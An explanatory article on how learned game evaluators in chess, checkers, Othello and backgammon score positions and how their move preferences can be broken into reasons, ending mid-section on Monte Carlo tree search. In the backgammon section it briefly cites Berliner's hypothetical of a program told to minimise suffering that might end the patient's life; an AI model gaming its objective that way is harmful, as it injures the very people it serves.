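# Explaining why a learned game evaluator prefers one move to another

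## What does it mean to explain an evaluator's preference?

Programs that play chess, Go, backgammon and similar games choose moves using an evaluator, a function that takes a position and returns one number for how good it is for one side. A position includes everything needed to continue the game under its rules: where the pieces are, whose turn it is and, in chess, a few details such as the right to castle. The program evaluates the positions its possible moves lead to and plays the move with the best number. Players who study with such a program, and the programmers who maintain it, often want to know why it chose one move over another, but they can't learn that from the move and its number alone.

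The oldest evaluators are formulas that a person can read. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, describes them as a sum of weighted terms:

h(s) = c₁f₁(s) + c₂f₂(s) + … + cₙfₙ(s)

Here s is the position, each f is a feature (a measurable property of the position, such as the material balance or the number of legal moves), and each c is a fixed weight. An evaluator of this form is linear. A typical chess version has features for material, mobility, king safety and control of the centre.

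Many newer evaluators are neural networks. They pass a plain description of the board through layers of learned arithmetic, and their weights have no labels. In August 2020 the developers of Stockfish, the leading chess program, added a network that works from basic inputs, alongside a function of chess concepts that experts had written by hand. The network is an NNUE, an "efficiently updatable" design that lets the program recompute only part of the network after a typical move. It soon became the main evaluator, and the developers deleted the handwritten function in 2023, according to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025).

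### What the number measures

Chess programs usually report their scores in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) notes that some tools report scores from White's side and others from the side of whoever is to move. A score of +100 centipawns (+1.00) once meant an advantage worth about one pawn, but this is now only loosely true. According to the Stockfish FAQ, network scores depend much less on material, so the developers tied the scale to results. A score of +1.00 now means a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong copy of Stockfish. A score of 0.00 means equal chances of winning and losing, and a draw in nearly every game.

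The pawn scale used to display evaluations is a convention. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) lists a code change that recalculated the conversion from Stockfish's internal units to displayed pawns. According to the change's note, only the displayed values change, so the program plays exactly as before.

Other conversions give other answers. Lichess, a free chess site, takes games between players rated around 2300 as its benchmark. A user quotes its formula in the forum thread *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?*:

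Win% = 50 + 50 × (2 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns)) − 1)

For +100 centipawns this gives about 59%. On Stockfish's own scale, the same +1.00 means winning half the games and drawing almost all the rest, for an expected score of about 75% if a draw counts as half a win.

Expected score differs from the probability of winning when draws are possible. Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) describes how that program, an open-source neural-network engine, at first used a single number that counted draws as half-wins. Since July 2019 its networks have given separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. An expected score of 0.5 could describe a dead draw or a wild position that either side might win, and a person asking for an explanation would want a very different one in each case.

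### Where the number comes from

The weights can be learned from the results of games instead of chosen by hand. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes how DeepMind's AlphaZero learned, entirely from games against itself, to output a value v that estimates the expected final result z from position s, written v ≈ E[z|s].

A program can also learn from its own later scores. Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver, in *KnightCap*, describe a chess program of the late 1990s that used temporal-difference learning. After a game, the method takes the evaluator V and computes the difference between the scores of successive positions:

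d = V(next position) − V(this position)

If the evaluator were accurate, these differences would average zero. When they don't, the method shifts the weights so that the earlier score moves towards the later one. A setting called λ controls how far back the correction reaches. At λ = 0 each score moves towards the next score, and at λ = 1 towards the final result. KnightCap began with every weight at zero except the values of the pieces. Its rating on an internet chess server rose from 1650 to 2150 in 308 games.

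A third kind of target is the score that a program reaches after looking ahead, which a network can learn to predict from the position alone. Stockfish's first networks learned this way in 2020, from the scores of millions of positions searched to moderate depth. *Understanding Training against Q as Knowledge Distillation* (Cyanogenoid, 2018) relates training on search scores to distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs. As of 2026, the teacher can be a different program. Stockfish 19's developers trained its evaluator on hundreds of billions of positions, all of which they had rescored with a strong Leela network.

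A history of this kind explains how the weights got their values, but not why those weights give one position 40 centipawns more than another.

### A preference is a difference

"Preference" is a convenient word for a comparison of two numbers. The program prefers move A to move B when

V(position after A) > V(position after B)

with both scores taken from the side of the player who is choosing. So the thing to explain is the gap, and an explanation of one score alone doesn't touch it. Suppose White is a rook ahead, and the evaluator gives +520 after A and +480 after B. Somebody who asks why the position after A scores +520 should hear about the rook. Somebody who asks why the program prefers A should not, because White has the rook in both cases. The 40 centipawns come from something else, perhaps a safer king.

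In a linear evaluator, the features that the two positions share cancel exactly, so we can ignore them when explaining the preference. They may not cancel in a neural network, where a piece's effect can depend on everything else on the board. The same rook may add 500 centipawns to one position and 470 to the other.

The answer also depends on what B is. If B is a blunder, "B loses a knight" may be a complete explanation, but the reasons for rejecting the second-best move are usually subtler. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, define the task as giving "contrastive" explanations, which state what becomes true after the first of two candidate moves but not after the second. In their test positions, the alternative must score at least 75 centipawns below the best move but within 50 centipawns of the second-best, which keeps the comparison close to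 a real choice.

How large a preference looks depends on the scale. Under the Lichess formula, a gain of 100 centipawns raises the winning chance from 50% to 59% when the evaluation starts at 0, but only from 95% to about 96.5% when it starts at +800. Both scales rank the two moves in the same order, so the choice of scale affects how strong the preference looks more than which move is preferred.

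Search makes a preference harder to explain because the score beside a move usually belongs to a position several moves later, which may share few features with the current board. A program rarely evaluates only the positions directly after its candidate moves. It also tries the opponent's replies and its own answers to them, then applies the evaluator at the ends of these lines. (One move by one player is a ply.) In minimax search, the scores are then passed back up, with the program keeping the highest score at each of its own turns and the lowest at each of the opponent's. The resulting line of best play for both sides is the principal variation, and, as Baxter and colleagues explain, the score at the start is the evaluation of the last position in that line. The usual way to explain a preference between two moves is therefore to compare the last positions of their lines. This comparison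 can still miss part of the score, since Stockfish 18 and its successors adjust evaluations during the search according to patterns in the search itself. AlphaZero and Leela instead use Monte Carlo tree search, which averages over the many positions it visits, so a move's score doesn't come from a single position.

### Ways to inspect an evaluator

The most direct approach is to read the parameters. If an evaluator has a weight of 30 centipawns on some feature, anyone can see that one more unit of that feature adds 30 centipawns in every position. This works only if the features have meanings and are few enough to understand.

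Attribution divides an evaluator's output among its inputs, and can be used when a reader cannot interpret the weights. For example, one can remove a knight from the board, run the evaluator again and record how much the score changes. Repeating this for each piece produces a map of what the score depends on. The map does not show how the evaluator computes the score. It can show that the score depends heavily on the knight without showing whether the network responded to an attack, a defence or only an extra piece.

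The remaining approach is to trace the network's computation from layer to layer. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, for example, takes the moves that a chess network favours at each layer and measures how they would change quantities such as king safety. It uses the definitions of those quantities from the handwritten evaluation in Stockfish 8, released in 2016, because Stockfish has no newer evaluation that a person can read. Of the three approaches, tracing comes closest to showing how the score arises, but it is also the most laborious, and somebody still has to connect the numbers inside the network with ideas that a player would recognise.

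### A faithful account, a truth about the game and a rationale

A person who asks "why this move?" may be asking for different things. A faithful explanation reports what the evaluator actually computed, including any errors, and may be dull. A claim about the game, such as "after this move White can force a win", is true or false regardless of which program is running. An explanation can also satisfy a listener without anyone having checked whether it is faithful to the evaluator or true of the game.

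In *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) call that last kind a rationale. It justifies an action by how a human would think, without necessarily revealing how the program decided, and they contrast it with explanations that expose a system's inner workings. They asked people to play the arcade game Frogger and say aloud why they made each move, then trained a network to translate game states and actions into similar sentences. When the system says that the path ahead was clear, it gives a reason like those the players gave, whether or not the program chose the move for that reason. The researchers acknowledge that they give up an accurate view of the program's decision in exchange for quick explanations that non-experts can follow.

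Das and Chernova (2020), in *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance*, carried the distinction over to chess, where they wanted rationales that would help beginners improve. They stayed much closer to the computation, taking their reasons from the largest terms in Stockfish's handwritten evaluation, a weighted combination of over 100 factors. That evaluation had no variable for checkmate, so they had to add checkmate, along with checks and captures on the next move, as outside knowledge. "This move leads to checkmate" can therefore be true, and the most natural explanation, even though no term in the evaluator corresponds to it. The whole program does find checkmates, by searching until it reaches one, so whether that explanation is faithful depends on whether the question is about the evaluator alone or the evaluator with its search.

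Each kind of explanation needs its own test. Researchers can test a claim about the computation by changing the weight or piece it refers to and checking whether the score changes as predicted. Listeners can judge whether a rationale is clear and convincing, but their approval is not evidence that it is faithful. Press and Golubev test whether an explanation is true of the game by checking whether its idea separates good from bad among positions it was not fitted to. They state that this does not measure whether the idea reproduces the engine's reasoning.

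All three differ in a small constructed position. White has a king on f6, a bishop on d3 and a pawn on g6. Black has a king on g8 and a pawn on h7, and it is White's turn. Suppose the evaluator counts only material, using KnightCap's initial values (1 for a pawn, 4 for a bishop, 12 for a queen), and the program looks one ply ahead. If White's pawn captures on h7, White has a bishop and a pawn against a bare king, which scores +5. If the pawn advances to g7 instead, Black still has a pawn and the score is +4, so the program captures.

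The faithful account is that the capture removes Black's pawn, which counts for one point, while White's bishop and pawn count for five either way.

The other move is actually better. After the capture, Black's king moves to the corner on h8, a dark square. White's bishop moves only on light squares, so White can never drive the king away to promote the pawn, and the game is a draw. After the advance to g7, Black's king has no legal move, so Black must push its own pawn. White's bishop then gives check from c4, the king goes to h7, and White promotes and wins.

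A commentator justifying the capture might say that it wins Black's last pawn and gives check, and that White's own pawn is one step from becoming a queen. Many club players would accept that explanation. But the evaluator has no term for checks or for the distance to promotion, and its preference for the capture is wrong.

With a six-ply search, the same evaluator reverses its choice. The best line after the advance now ends with a queen and a bishop against a pawn, scored +15, while the best line after the capture still ends at +5. The faithful explanation is now that the program advances the pawn because that line ends with a queen on the board. This is much closer to the truth, but the evaluator's sum still doesn't include the colour of the corner square, which a teacher would mention first.

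## What do the weights of a linear evaluator tell you?

A linear evaluator's score is a weighted sum of features:

V = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

The weights of a linear evaluator show exactly how it scores a position, because they are part of the calculation. But how much you can learn from them about the game depends on how their values were set.

### How programs learn weights

In the 1950s Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a checkers program that adjusted its own weights. The 1959 version had a list of 38 features and used 16 of them at a time. Like KnightCap decades later, it learned by comparing each score with a later one. If the later score was higher, the program treated the features in its favour as having had too little weight. Samuel did not let the program change the weight on being ahead in pieces, because that term defined the task.

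The other weights were slow to settle. During the first 28 games, at least 20 different features had the largest weight at some point, and two regained it with their signs reversed. Reading the weights after ten games would have shown someone exactly what the program was computing at that point, but very little about checkers.

A faster method followed in 1967, when Samuel, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, described learning from the recorded games of masters. For each position in those games, the program computed every feature after every legal move. Then, taking one feature at a time, it counted how many alternatives had a lower value than the master's move (L) and how many had a higher one (H). The weight was

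C = (L − H) / (L + H)

A feature that is always highest after the master's move gets a weight of +1, and a feature unrelated to the choice gets about 0. In the opening, control of the back row got 0.33, so when an alternative differed from the master's move on that feature, the master's move had the higher value about two-thirds of the time.

Because this formula looks at each feature alone, it can't show what a feature adds once the others are known. Logistic regression fits all the weights together, usually to the results of games. Buro, in *Statistical Feature Combination for the Evaluation of Game Positions*, applied it to the board game Othello in 1995 and described this as its first use in game playing. The model turns the linear score into a probability:

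P(win) = 1 / (1 + exp(−V))

A score of 0 means a 50% chance. Rearranging the formula gives log(P / (1 − P)) = V, so each extra unit of a feature with weight w multiplies the odds of winning by exp(w). A weight of 0.7 roughly doubles them, which takes a 50% chance to 67% and a 90% chance to 95%. The fitting procedure looks for the weights that make the actual results as probable as possible. That is, it maximises the sum, over all the training positions, of

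y log P + (1 − y) log(1 − P)

where y is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and ½ for a draw.

How the weights can be interpreted depends on whether they were fitted to masters' moves or to game results. As Buro points out, doubling every weight leaves every choice of move unchanged, so a fit to masters' moves can determine only the ratios between weights. Samuel's weight of 0.33 for a guarded back row therefore doesn't measure how much it improves the chance of winning. A fit to results gives the scores themselves a meaning, which Buro's program used to compare positions from different stages of the game.

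### Piece values

The best-known weights in any game are the chess piece values that beginners learn: 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. *PAWN* (Tang, Davulcu and colleagues, 2026) traces them to the 18th-century Modenese School. Later systems mostly adjust the details. Grandmaster Larry Kaufman gives separate values for different stages of the game, and the table below shows his middlegame values.

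Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, estimated piece values from games that DeepMind's AlphaZero played against itself. They wanted a guide for people trying out new versions of chess, and ran the same procedure on the ordinary rules for comparison. For each position they recorded d, a list of how many more pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens the player had than the opponent, plus a constant. They then fitted

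g = tanh(w·d)

to the final result z of the game, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The tanh function is the logistic curve stretched to run from −1 to +1. The fit minimised the average of (z − g)² over positions from 10,000 games played at one second per move. Finally, the researchers divided each weight by the pawn's weight.

| Source of the values | Pawn | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
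|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Kaufman, middlegame with queens | 1 | 3.25 | 3.5 | 5 | 9.75 |
| AlphaZero's games, ordinary chess | 1 | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
| AlphaZero's games, pawns may also move sideways | 1 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

The first three rows are similar, but they can give different results for the same trade. Suppose a player can give up a bishop and a knight for a rook and a pawn. The trade is even under the traditional values, at 6 points for each side. The player loses 0.75 points under Kaufman's values and gains 0.25 under the values from AlphaZero's games. A program that counted only material would therefore make the trade with the AlphaZero values but not with Kaufman's.

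The piece values in the AlphaZero row come from a fit to the final results of the games. Tang and colleagues describe them as derived from AlphaZero's "predicted" outcomes, but the fit didn't use the network's value output. The network affected the values only by helping to choose the moves, so a different program that played the same 10,000 games would yield exactly the same values. They therefore measure what an extra knight, for example, tends to be worth when AlphaZero plays both sides quickly.

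To learn about the network itself, a researcher could instead fit piece counts to its value output and report how much of the variation they leave unexplained. A close fit would show that the network's scores follow material in positions of that kind. It wouldn't show that anything inside the network works like a weight for knights, since many different computations can produce scores that rise with the number of knights. The fit would also give each piece a single average value, though a piece's effect on a neural network's score varies from position to position.

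Tomašev and colleagues warn against treating their values as a gold standard, because AlphaZero's games are less diverse than human games and tend to last longer. They argue that their values for the new versions of chess are probably about right, because the same method roughly recovers the established values for ordinary chess. This comparison is a sensible check on the method, but it can't test the new values directly.

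### When a weight misleads

In the last row of the table, where pawns may move sideways, the knight's value falls from 3.05 to 1.8 mainly because values are measured in pawns and the pawn has become stronger. The knight has hardly changed relative to the queen, which is worth about 3.1 knights under the ordinary rules and 3.3 under the new ones.

The weights within a single evaluator also depend on the units of their features. Suppose an evaluator gives 4 centipawns for each legal move and 30 for a castled king. A side with 15 more legal moves than its opponent gains 60 centipawns from them, twice what it would gain from having castled, even though the weight on castling is larger. If the programmer counted legal moves in tens, their weight would become 40 and every score would stay the same. So the size of a weight means little until we multiply it by how much the feature usually varies.

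Correlated features create a deeper problem. Suppose two features were always equal in the training games. If f stands for their common value, then

w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ = (w₁ + w₂)f

and the games can determine only the sum of the two weights. Weights of (30, 10) and (10, 30) fit equally well, as do (40, 0) and (50, −10). Now a position turns up that has one unit of the first feature and none of the second. The evaluator with weights (30, 10) scores it at 30, and the evaluator with weights (10, 30) scores it at 10.

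If one move leads to a position with only the first feature and another leads to a position with only the second, the two evaluators prefer different moves, each by 20 centipawns. The weights faithfully explain each preference, but nothing in the training games supports either one. One evaluator does give the first feature more weight, but that isn't evidence that the feature matters more in the game.

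The pair of weights you get depends on the fitting method. A method that starts both weights at zero and improves them in small steps changes both by the same amount at each step, so it ends at (20, 20). Samuel's formula gives each feature the full weight it would have had alone, so the evaluator counts the shared property twice. Buro's procedure has to invert a matrix that has no inverse when two features are identical, so it can't return any weights until someone removes one of them.

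Features in real games are more often nearly equal than exactly equal, and then the way weight is split between them can depend on the few positions where they differ. Samuel knew that his list of features was redundant. He once entered the same feature twice under different names to see how much its fate depended on when the program happened to introduce it. In his later work, he tried to measure how much his features depended on one another, and called the experiments "quite inconclusive".

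A weight can also include the effect of a feature missing from the list. Chess players usually add a bonus for having both bishops, but the model fitted to AlphaZero's games has no term for it, so some of the bishop's 3.33 may reflect the value of having the pair. An omission can even reverse a weight's sign. Suppose doubled pawns (two pawns of one colour on the same file) lower a position's value by 15 centipawns, but in the training positions they always come with an open file for a rook, which adds 25. An evaluator that counts doubled pawns but not open files will learn a weight of +10 for doubled pawns, and will add 10 centipawns for them even in positions with no open file.

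Buro points out that a statistical fit can give small weights to the most important features. Strong players all know these features and try to maximise them, so the features barely vary in games between strong players. In Othello, corners are so valuable that good players seldom give one away for nothing. Buro therefore trained on about 60,000 games that early, weaker versions of two programs played from mostly unbalanced starting positions. Some games contained gross errors, such as falling into a trap that lost a corner, and he argued that without such errors the fit could not have found a reasonable weight for corners. A small weight may mean that a feature is unimportant, or that all the players in the training games already looked after it.

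Reading only the largest weights can also mislead, because an explanation that names the top three features may leave out the ones that decided the move. Samuel saw signs that many weak features could occasionally together outweigh a strong one. When he replayed the six worst moves from a series of games against the American blind champion, cutting the evaluator from 15 features to 10 clearly improved two of them. Six moves are limited evidence, and he acknowledged that the shorter list might have caused mistakes elsewhere.

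### One weight for every situation

Even a perfectly fitted weight is an average over all the situations in which its feature occurs. Samuel therefore divided the game into six phases by the number of pieces left and gave each phase its own weights. The weight for control of the back row rose from 0.33 in the first phase to 0.81 in the fifth, then was no longer among the 19 largest in the sixth. The weight for a feature labelled DIAGL went from −0.21 to +0.39, a change of sign that a single weight for the whole game would have hidden.

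Features can also depend on one another within a phase. Samuel called the assumption of linearity incorrect and replaced the sum with signature tables, which store a learned value for each combination of a few features. He compared the two methods using his formula for C, this time applied to the evaluator's whole score. After training on more than 180,000 book moves, the linear evaluator reached a C of 0.26, which means it scored 63% of the alternatives below the master's move. The tables reached 0.48, or 74%. The drawback is that the tables don't give each feature a weight of its own.

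Adding terms for pairs of features doesn't always make a program stronger. Buro tested a quadratic evaluator, which has such terms, against the linear one from logistic regression, and the linear version scored 61.8% over 200 games. When the quadratic version got about a quarter more time to make up for its slower calculations, it still scored slightly under half, although a margin that small could be chance.

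Backgammon shows what can go wrong between these two extremes. Each player races 15 pieces, called men, around a board according to dice rolls, and may send a lone enemy man back to the start by landing on it. The dice allow so many continuations that programs of the 1970s could hardly search at all. Hans Berliner, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chose the game for that reason when he began a program called BKG in 1974. BKG relied almost entirely on its evaluator to choose moves, so its mistakes are unusually easy to interpret.

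Berliner (1977) recounts in *Experiences in Evaluation with BKG, a Program That Plays Backgammon* that until the end of 1976 the program used one linear formula for every position in which the two sides could still hit or block each other. Most of the program's strength came from two carefully built features, which measured the danger of losing a lone man and the difficulty of getting past a blockade. The formula could express how useful a feature was in general, but not in particular circumstances.

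He then sorted positions into classes and gave each class its own linear formula. BKG played much better, but it began to make errors at the boundaries between classes. If the natural way into a new class was briefly dangerous, the program avoided it unless it had no safe alternative. It might also hold on to an advantage that counted for a lot in the old formula but not in the new one. For example, it tended not to release trapped enemy men even when releasing them would have left it well ahead in a straight race.

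Berliner first tried special functions that applied only when a move crossed from one class to another. But the same position could then receive two different scores, depending on the position before it, so he dropped them. Instead, he used each formula to pick the best move within its own class, and the program then compared those moves by their estimated chances of winning.

Two years later, Berliner's *On the Construction of Evaluation Functions for Large Domains* (1979) traced the errors to the boundaries themselves and named the problem the "blemish effect". Where a small change in the position causes a jump in the score, a program will rush to make the change if that raises its score and delay it as long as possible if that lowers it. His chess example is a king in the corner, which is well placed in the middlegame and badly placed in the endgame. Suppose the corner is worth +40 centipawns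 in the middlegame and −30 in the endgame, and the endgame formula takes over after the next exchange of pieces. The exchange then appears to lose 70 centipawns, so the program may play a worse move to avoid it, even though an endgame is coming anyway. A faithful explanation of that preference would be that the exchange switches formulas, which no chess player would recognise as a reason.

The remedy is to let the weight change gradually:

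w = p × w(middlegame) + (1 − p) × w(endgame)

Here p falls from 1 to 0 as pieces leave the board. If one exchange lowers p by 0.1, the value of the king's corner drops by only 7 centipawns. Chess programmers commonly blend opening or middlegame weights with endgame weights this way in handwritten evaluators, and call the result a tapered evaluation.

BKG used a more general version:

V = A₁F₁ + A₂F₂ + … + AₙFₙ

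Each F is a function of the features, and each A is a coefficient that depends on the situation, such as the stage of the game or how easy it will be to win. Berliner found that about six of these coefficients were enough for dozens of features. They have to vary slowly, because a program that can easily change a coefficient may exploit it. He gives the example of a program told to minimise suffering, defined as the intensity of pain multiplied by its duration, which might end the patient's life. Where no slowly varying coefficient would work, he fixed the coefficient at its value in the current position while the program compared moves.

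*Backgammon Computer Program Beats World Champion* (Berliner, 1980) reports that the last version before these changes solved 45% of the problems in an intermediate textbook, and a later version solved 66%. The later version also won about 60% of the points when the two played each other. But it had received at least eight more months of work, including new knowledge about the game, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of smoothness. The program beat the world champion 7–1, but in a single short match of a game where luck plays a large part.

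Berliner also suggested that sudden jumps explained why Samuel's program had not improved with nonlinear terms. This seems to conflict with Samuel's own figures, in which the tables matched masters' moves clearly better than the linear formula did. Both could be right if the tables chose better moves on average but occasionally made a serious mistake at a jump, because such occasional mistakes would hardly affect Samuel's measure.

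A varying coefficient makes a preference slightly harder to read. Suppose a term is worth AF in one position and A′F′ in another. The difference splits into two parts:

A′F′ − AF = A(F′ − F) + F′(A′ − A)

The first part comes from a change in the feature, and the second from a change in its coefficient. When the coefficient is frozen, the second part is zero, and a person can explain the term as in an ordinary linear evaluator. QBKG, a later version of BKG, was built to give such explanations of its moves. When the coefficient is free to vary, the second part can account for the entire change. In the chess example, the king never leaves its corner, so all 7 centipawns come from the change in weight. The accurate explanation is that the corner now counts for less, not that the king moved to a worse square.

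## How is a difference in score turned into reasons?

With a linear evaluator, the gap between two moves splits into one term for each feature. Subtracting one weighted sum from the other gives

V(A) − V(B) = w₁(f₁(A) − f₁(B)) + w₂(f₂(A) − f₂(B)) + … + wₙ(fₙ(A) − fₙ(B))

where f₁(A) is the value of the first feature in the position that move A leads to. Each term is that feature's contribution to the preference. Positive contributions are reasons for A, negative ones are reasons for B, and together they make up the whole gap.

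Suppose A gives up a pawn to make White's pieces more active, while B keeps the pawn.

| Feature | Weight (centipawns) | Value after A minus value after B | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| White's pawns minus Black's | 100 | −1 | −100 |
| White's legal moves minus Black's | 4 | +20 | +80 |
| Pawns sheltering White's king | 12 | +2 | +24 |
| White's isolated pawns | −15 | −1 | +15 |
| Total | | | +19 |

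An isolated pawn has no friendly pawn on a neighbouring file. It is a weakness, so its weight is negative, and having one fewer raises A's score. Overall, the evaluator scores A 19 centipawns higher.

This table explains the preference completely and faithfully. It may still be a poor guide to chess, for instance if training split weight arbitrarily among correlated features.

Contributions also add across comparisons. If move A is 24 centipawns ahead of move B on king shelter, and B is 10 ahead of move C, then A is 34 ahead of C. A program that stores one list of feature values for each of 30 legal moves can therefore explain its preference in any of the 435 possible pairs by subtracting one list from the other.

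The same sum can be used in reverse to learn weights from preferences. In *A Moderately Successful Attempt to Train Chess Evaluation Functions of Different Strengths*, Paulsen and Fürnkranz (2010) took each move in a collection of amateur games as a sign that the player preferred it to the alternatives, which averaged about 29. They looked for weights that made the sum positive for the chosen move. The resulting evaluators valued a queen at only slightly more than five pawns. Paulsen and Fürnkranz guessed that weak players often blunder even after winning a queen, so having one decides fewer of their games. A table of contributions using these weights would show the evaluator's preferences exactly, but it would always undervalue the queen.

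### How many reasons are enough?

Four contributions are easy to read, but few people would finish the list from an evaluator with a hundred terms. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) proposes shortening the list to a minimal sufficient explanation, which is the smallest set of advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages.

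In the example, A's only disadvantage is the lost pawn, at 100 centipawns. Mobility alone is worth 80, which is not enough to outweigh the pawn. Mobility and king shelter together are worth 104, so the explanation is that A gives up a pawn but gains more than a pawn's worth of mobility and shelter. A's better pawn structure is also an advantage, but A would still score higher without it.

To find the smallest set of advantages that outweighs the disadvantages, the program adds advantages from the largest downwards and stops when their total exceeds the total of the disadvantages. At each step, no other set of the same size can have a larger total, so no smaller set would have been enough.

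Juozapaitis and colleagues also select the disadvantages that make all of these advantages necessary. They leave out the smallest chosen advantage, which here reduces the total from 104 to 80, and find the fewest disadvantages that add up to more than the reduced total. The lost pawn alone exceeds 80, so mobility would not outweigh it without king shelter.

A minimal sufficient explanation proves that the evaluator prefers A, but doesn't show by how much. The two chosen advantages outweigh the pawn by 4 centipawns, while A's full lead is 19. A small change in the lead can also change the explanation. If A had one more disadvantage worth 5 centipawns, it would still lead by 14, but the two chosen advantages, worth 104 together, would no longer outweigh the disadvantages. The explanation would then need all three advantages.

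When A has no disadvantages, the set is empty. Juozapaitis and colleagues reasonably interpret this as showing that A is better in every respect. But a beginner who asks why a program captured a free queen needs to hear about the queen, so a practical tool would still have to name the largest advantage.

The length of the explanation also depends on how the programmer divides the features. Suppose the evaluator counted mobility separately for knights, bishops, rooks and queens, and each count contributed 20 centipawns. The scores would not change, but the explanation would need five reasons instead of two and would begin with king shelter.

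An earlier test showed that explanations can be very short. In *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, Erwig, Fern and colleagues trained a program to collect fruit on a grid while avoiding lightning. It had nine possible reasons for a move, one for each of the eight fruits and one for the lightning. In one position, the program preferred right to up because three fruits contributed 0.22, against disadvantages totalling 0.20. It preferred right to left because a single fruit contributed 0.14, against disadvantages totalling 0.12. One reason was enough for the vast majority of all pairs of moves. Explanations of chess moves may not be as short, because chess features overlap much more than the fruits, which were separate objects in fixed places.

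### QBKG and its tree of concepts

The problem of choosing the right level of detail had already come up with Berliner's backgammon program. *The QBKG System* (Berliner and Ackley, 1982) describes a version that could answer questions about why it chose one move over another.

QBKG arranged its knowledge as a tree. The overall score was at the top, with broad concepts below it. Each broad concept combined more specific ones, down to features measured on the board. To compare two moves, the program started at the top and worked down to the level where significant differences appeared. It could explain its preference using a broad concept when that was enough, and go into detail when the broad concept hid a difference between the moves.

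To do this, QBKG needed a threshold at each level for how large a difference had to be to mention. Suppose the threshold for the overall score is T. If a concept has coefficient A, a difference of D in the concept changes the score by A × D, so D has to be at least T/A. QBKG therefore divided the threshold by each coefficient as it moved down the levels, which meant that a concept with a small coefficient needed a large difference to count.

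Some invented numbers show why the descent is useful. Let the threshold for the overall score be 10, and let a concept called "position" have a coefficient of 0.5, which makes its own threshold 20. Position combines two more specific concepts:

| Concept | Coefficient within position | Threshold | Difference between the moves | Effect on position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade | 0.4 | 20 / 0.4 = 50 | +60 | +24 |
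| Safety of lone men | 0.5 | 20 / 0.5 = 40 | −44 | −22 |

The two moves differ by only 2 on position, far below the threshold of 20 for position. A program that stopped there would report that they were about equal. One level down, the moves differ significantly on both components, so the program can explain that the first move builds a better blockade but leaves lone men in more danger.

Thresholds can also miss small advantages that add up to a large one. If three broad concepts each contribute 9 points to the same move, the overall difference is 27, above the threshold of 10, but none is significant by itself. A minimal sufficient explanation would include small advantages like these if it needed them to outweigh a disadvantage. A tree can also group many small features under one concept and report their total, so splitting mobility into four parts wouldn't cause this problem as long as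 the parts stayed under one heading.

According to Berliner and Ackley, QBKG could analyse possible moves in a wide variety of backgammon positions. Its comments were faithful by design, because it took its reasons from the same concepts and coefficients that it used to choose its moves.

### What search changes

QBKG could compare the positions immediately after each of two moves because it searched very little. In chess this often fails, because a move that gives up a pawn usually leaves it where the opponent can take it. The loss of 100 centipawns in the earlier example would not appear until after the opponent's reply. To avoid this, Paulsen and Fürnkranz described each move by the features of the position at the end of its principal variation.

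In *Automated Chess Tutor*, Sadikov, Možina and colleagues (2007) generated comments on a move by comparing the current position with the one at the end of the principal variation that began with that move. They used Crafty, a strong free chess program whose evaluator was a weighted sum of features, and listed the features that had changed between the two positions. If knight centralisation and king safety had improved, the tutor would comment that the move aimed to centralise the knight and make the king safer. Both positions had to be quiet, because an evaluation in the middle of a series of captures is unreliable.

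Even when the change in a feature is correct, the feature's name can mislead. Crafty had a term that reduced a bishop's value when its side's pawns stood on squares of the bishop's colour. This term improves if the pawns move off those squares, but also if the bishop leaves the board. The tutor therefore used rules to check the context, and in the second case it would report that the bad bishop had been exchanged.

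Comparing the current position with the end of one line shows what the move leads to, but not why the program prefers it. If White gets castled in the lines after both A and B, "this improves the king's safety" is true of either move. To explain the preference, we need to subtract one change from the other:

(V(end of A) − V(now)) − (V(end of B) − V(now)) = V(end of A) − V(end of B)

When two moves are compared, the current position's score cancels, leaving the difference between the scores at the ends of the two lines. With a linear evaluator, this difference splits into contributions from each feature, as before. Sadikov and colleagues planned for their tutor to compare a poor move with the best one, but described this part of it as highly experimental.

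They also found that the position at the end of a line may not show the mistake a teacher would want to point out. In their example, White moves a pawn and gives Black's knight a strong outpost, a square from which White can't easily drive it away. Later in the line, Black exchanges that knight for a bishop, which breaks up White's pair of bishops and doubles White's pawns. The outpost is gone by the end, so the tutor's comments are about the bishops and the pawns. These comments accurately reflect the score, which does include both features. But they leave out how the line reached that position, and White might well avoid the exchange in a real game.

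Comparing the final positions of two lines explains the difference between their scores, but not why the players would choose the moves that lead there. Each move in a principal variation is a choice between alternatives, and a reader may ask why White allows the exchange or why Black doesn't keep the knight. To answer, the program would have to compare the line with others that branch off from it.

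Sometimes the program hasn't calculated the second score. *Study and improvement of search algorithms in two-players perfect information games* (2025) describes principal variation search, a common method that assumes the first move it examines is the best. The program gives every other move a faster, restricted search, and repeats it in full only if the move isn't worse. If the program rejects B, the search may therefore show only that B's score is no higher than A's, which leaves no exact gap, such as 19 centipawns, to divide into reasons. Someone who wants an explanation has to ask for a full search of B, which the program didn't need for its decision.

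The two lines may also differ in length. *Chess AI* (2021) explains that Stockfish searches promising lines more deeply than its stated depth and unpromising ones less deeply. If one line stops before a pawn is captured and the other stops after, material will appear as a reason for the preference even though both moves eventually lose the pawn.

Programs that use Monte Carlo tree search have no single pair of positions to compare, because a move's score is an average of many evaluations v:

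Q(A) = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_N) / N

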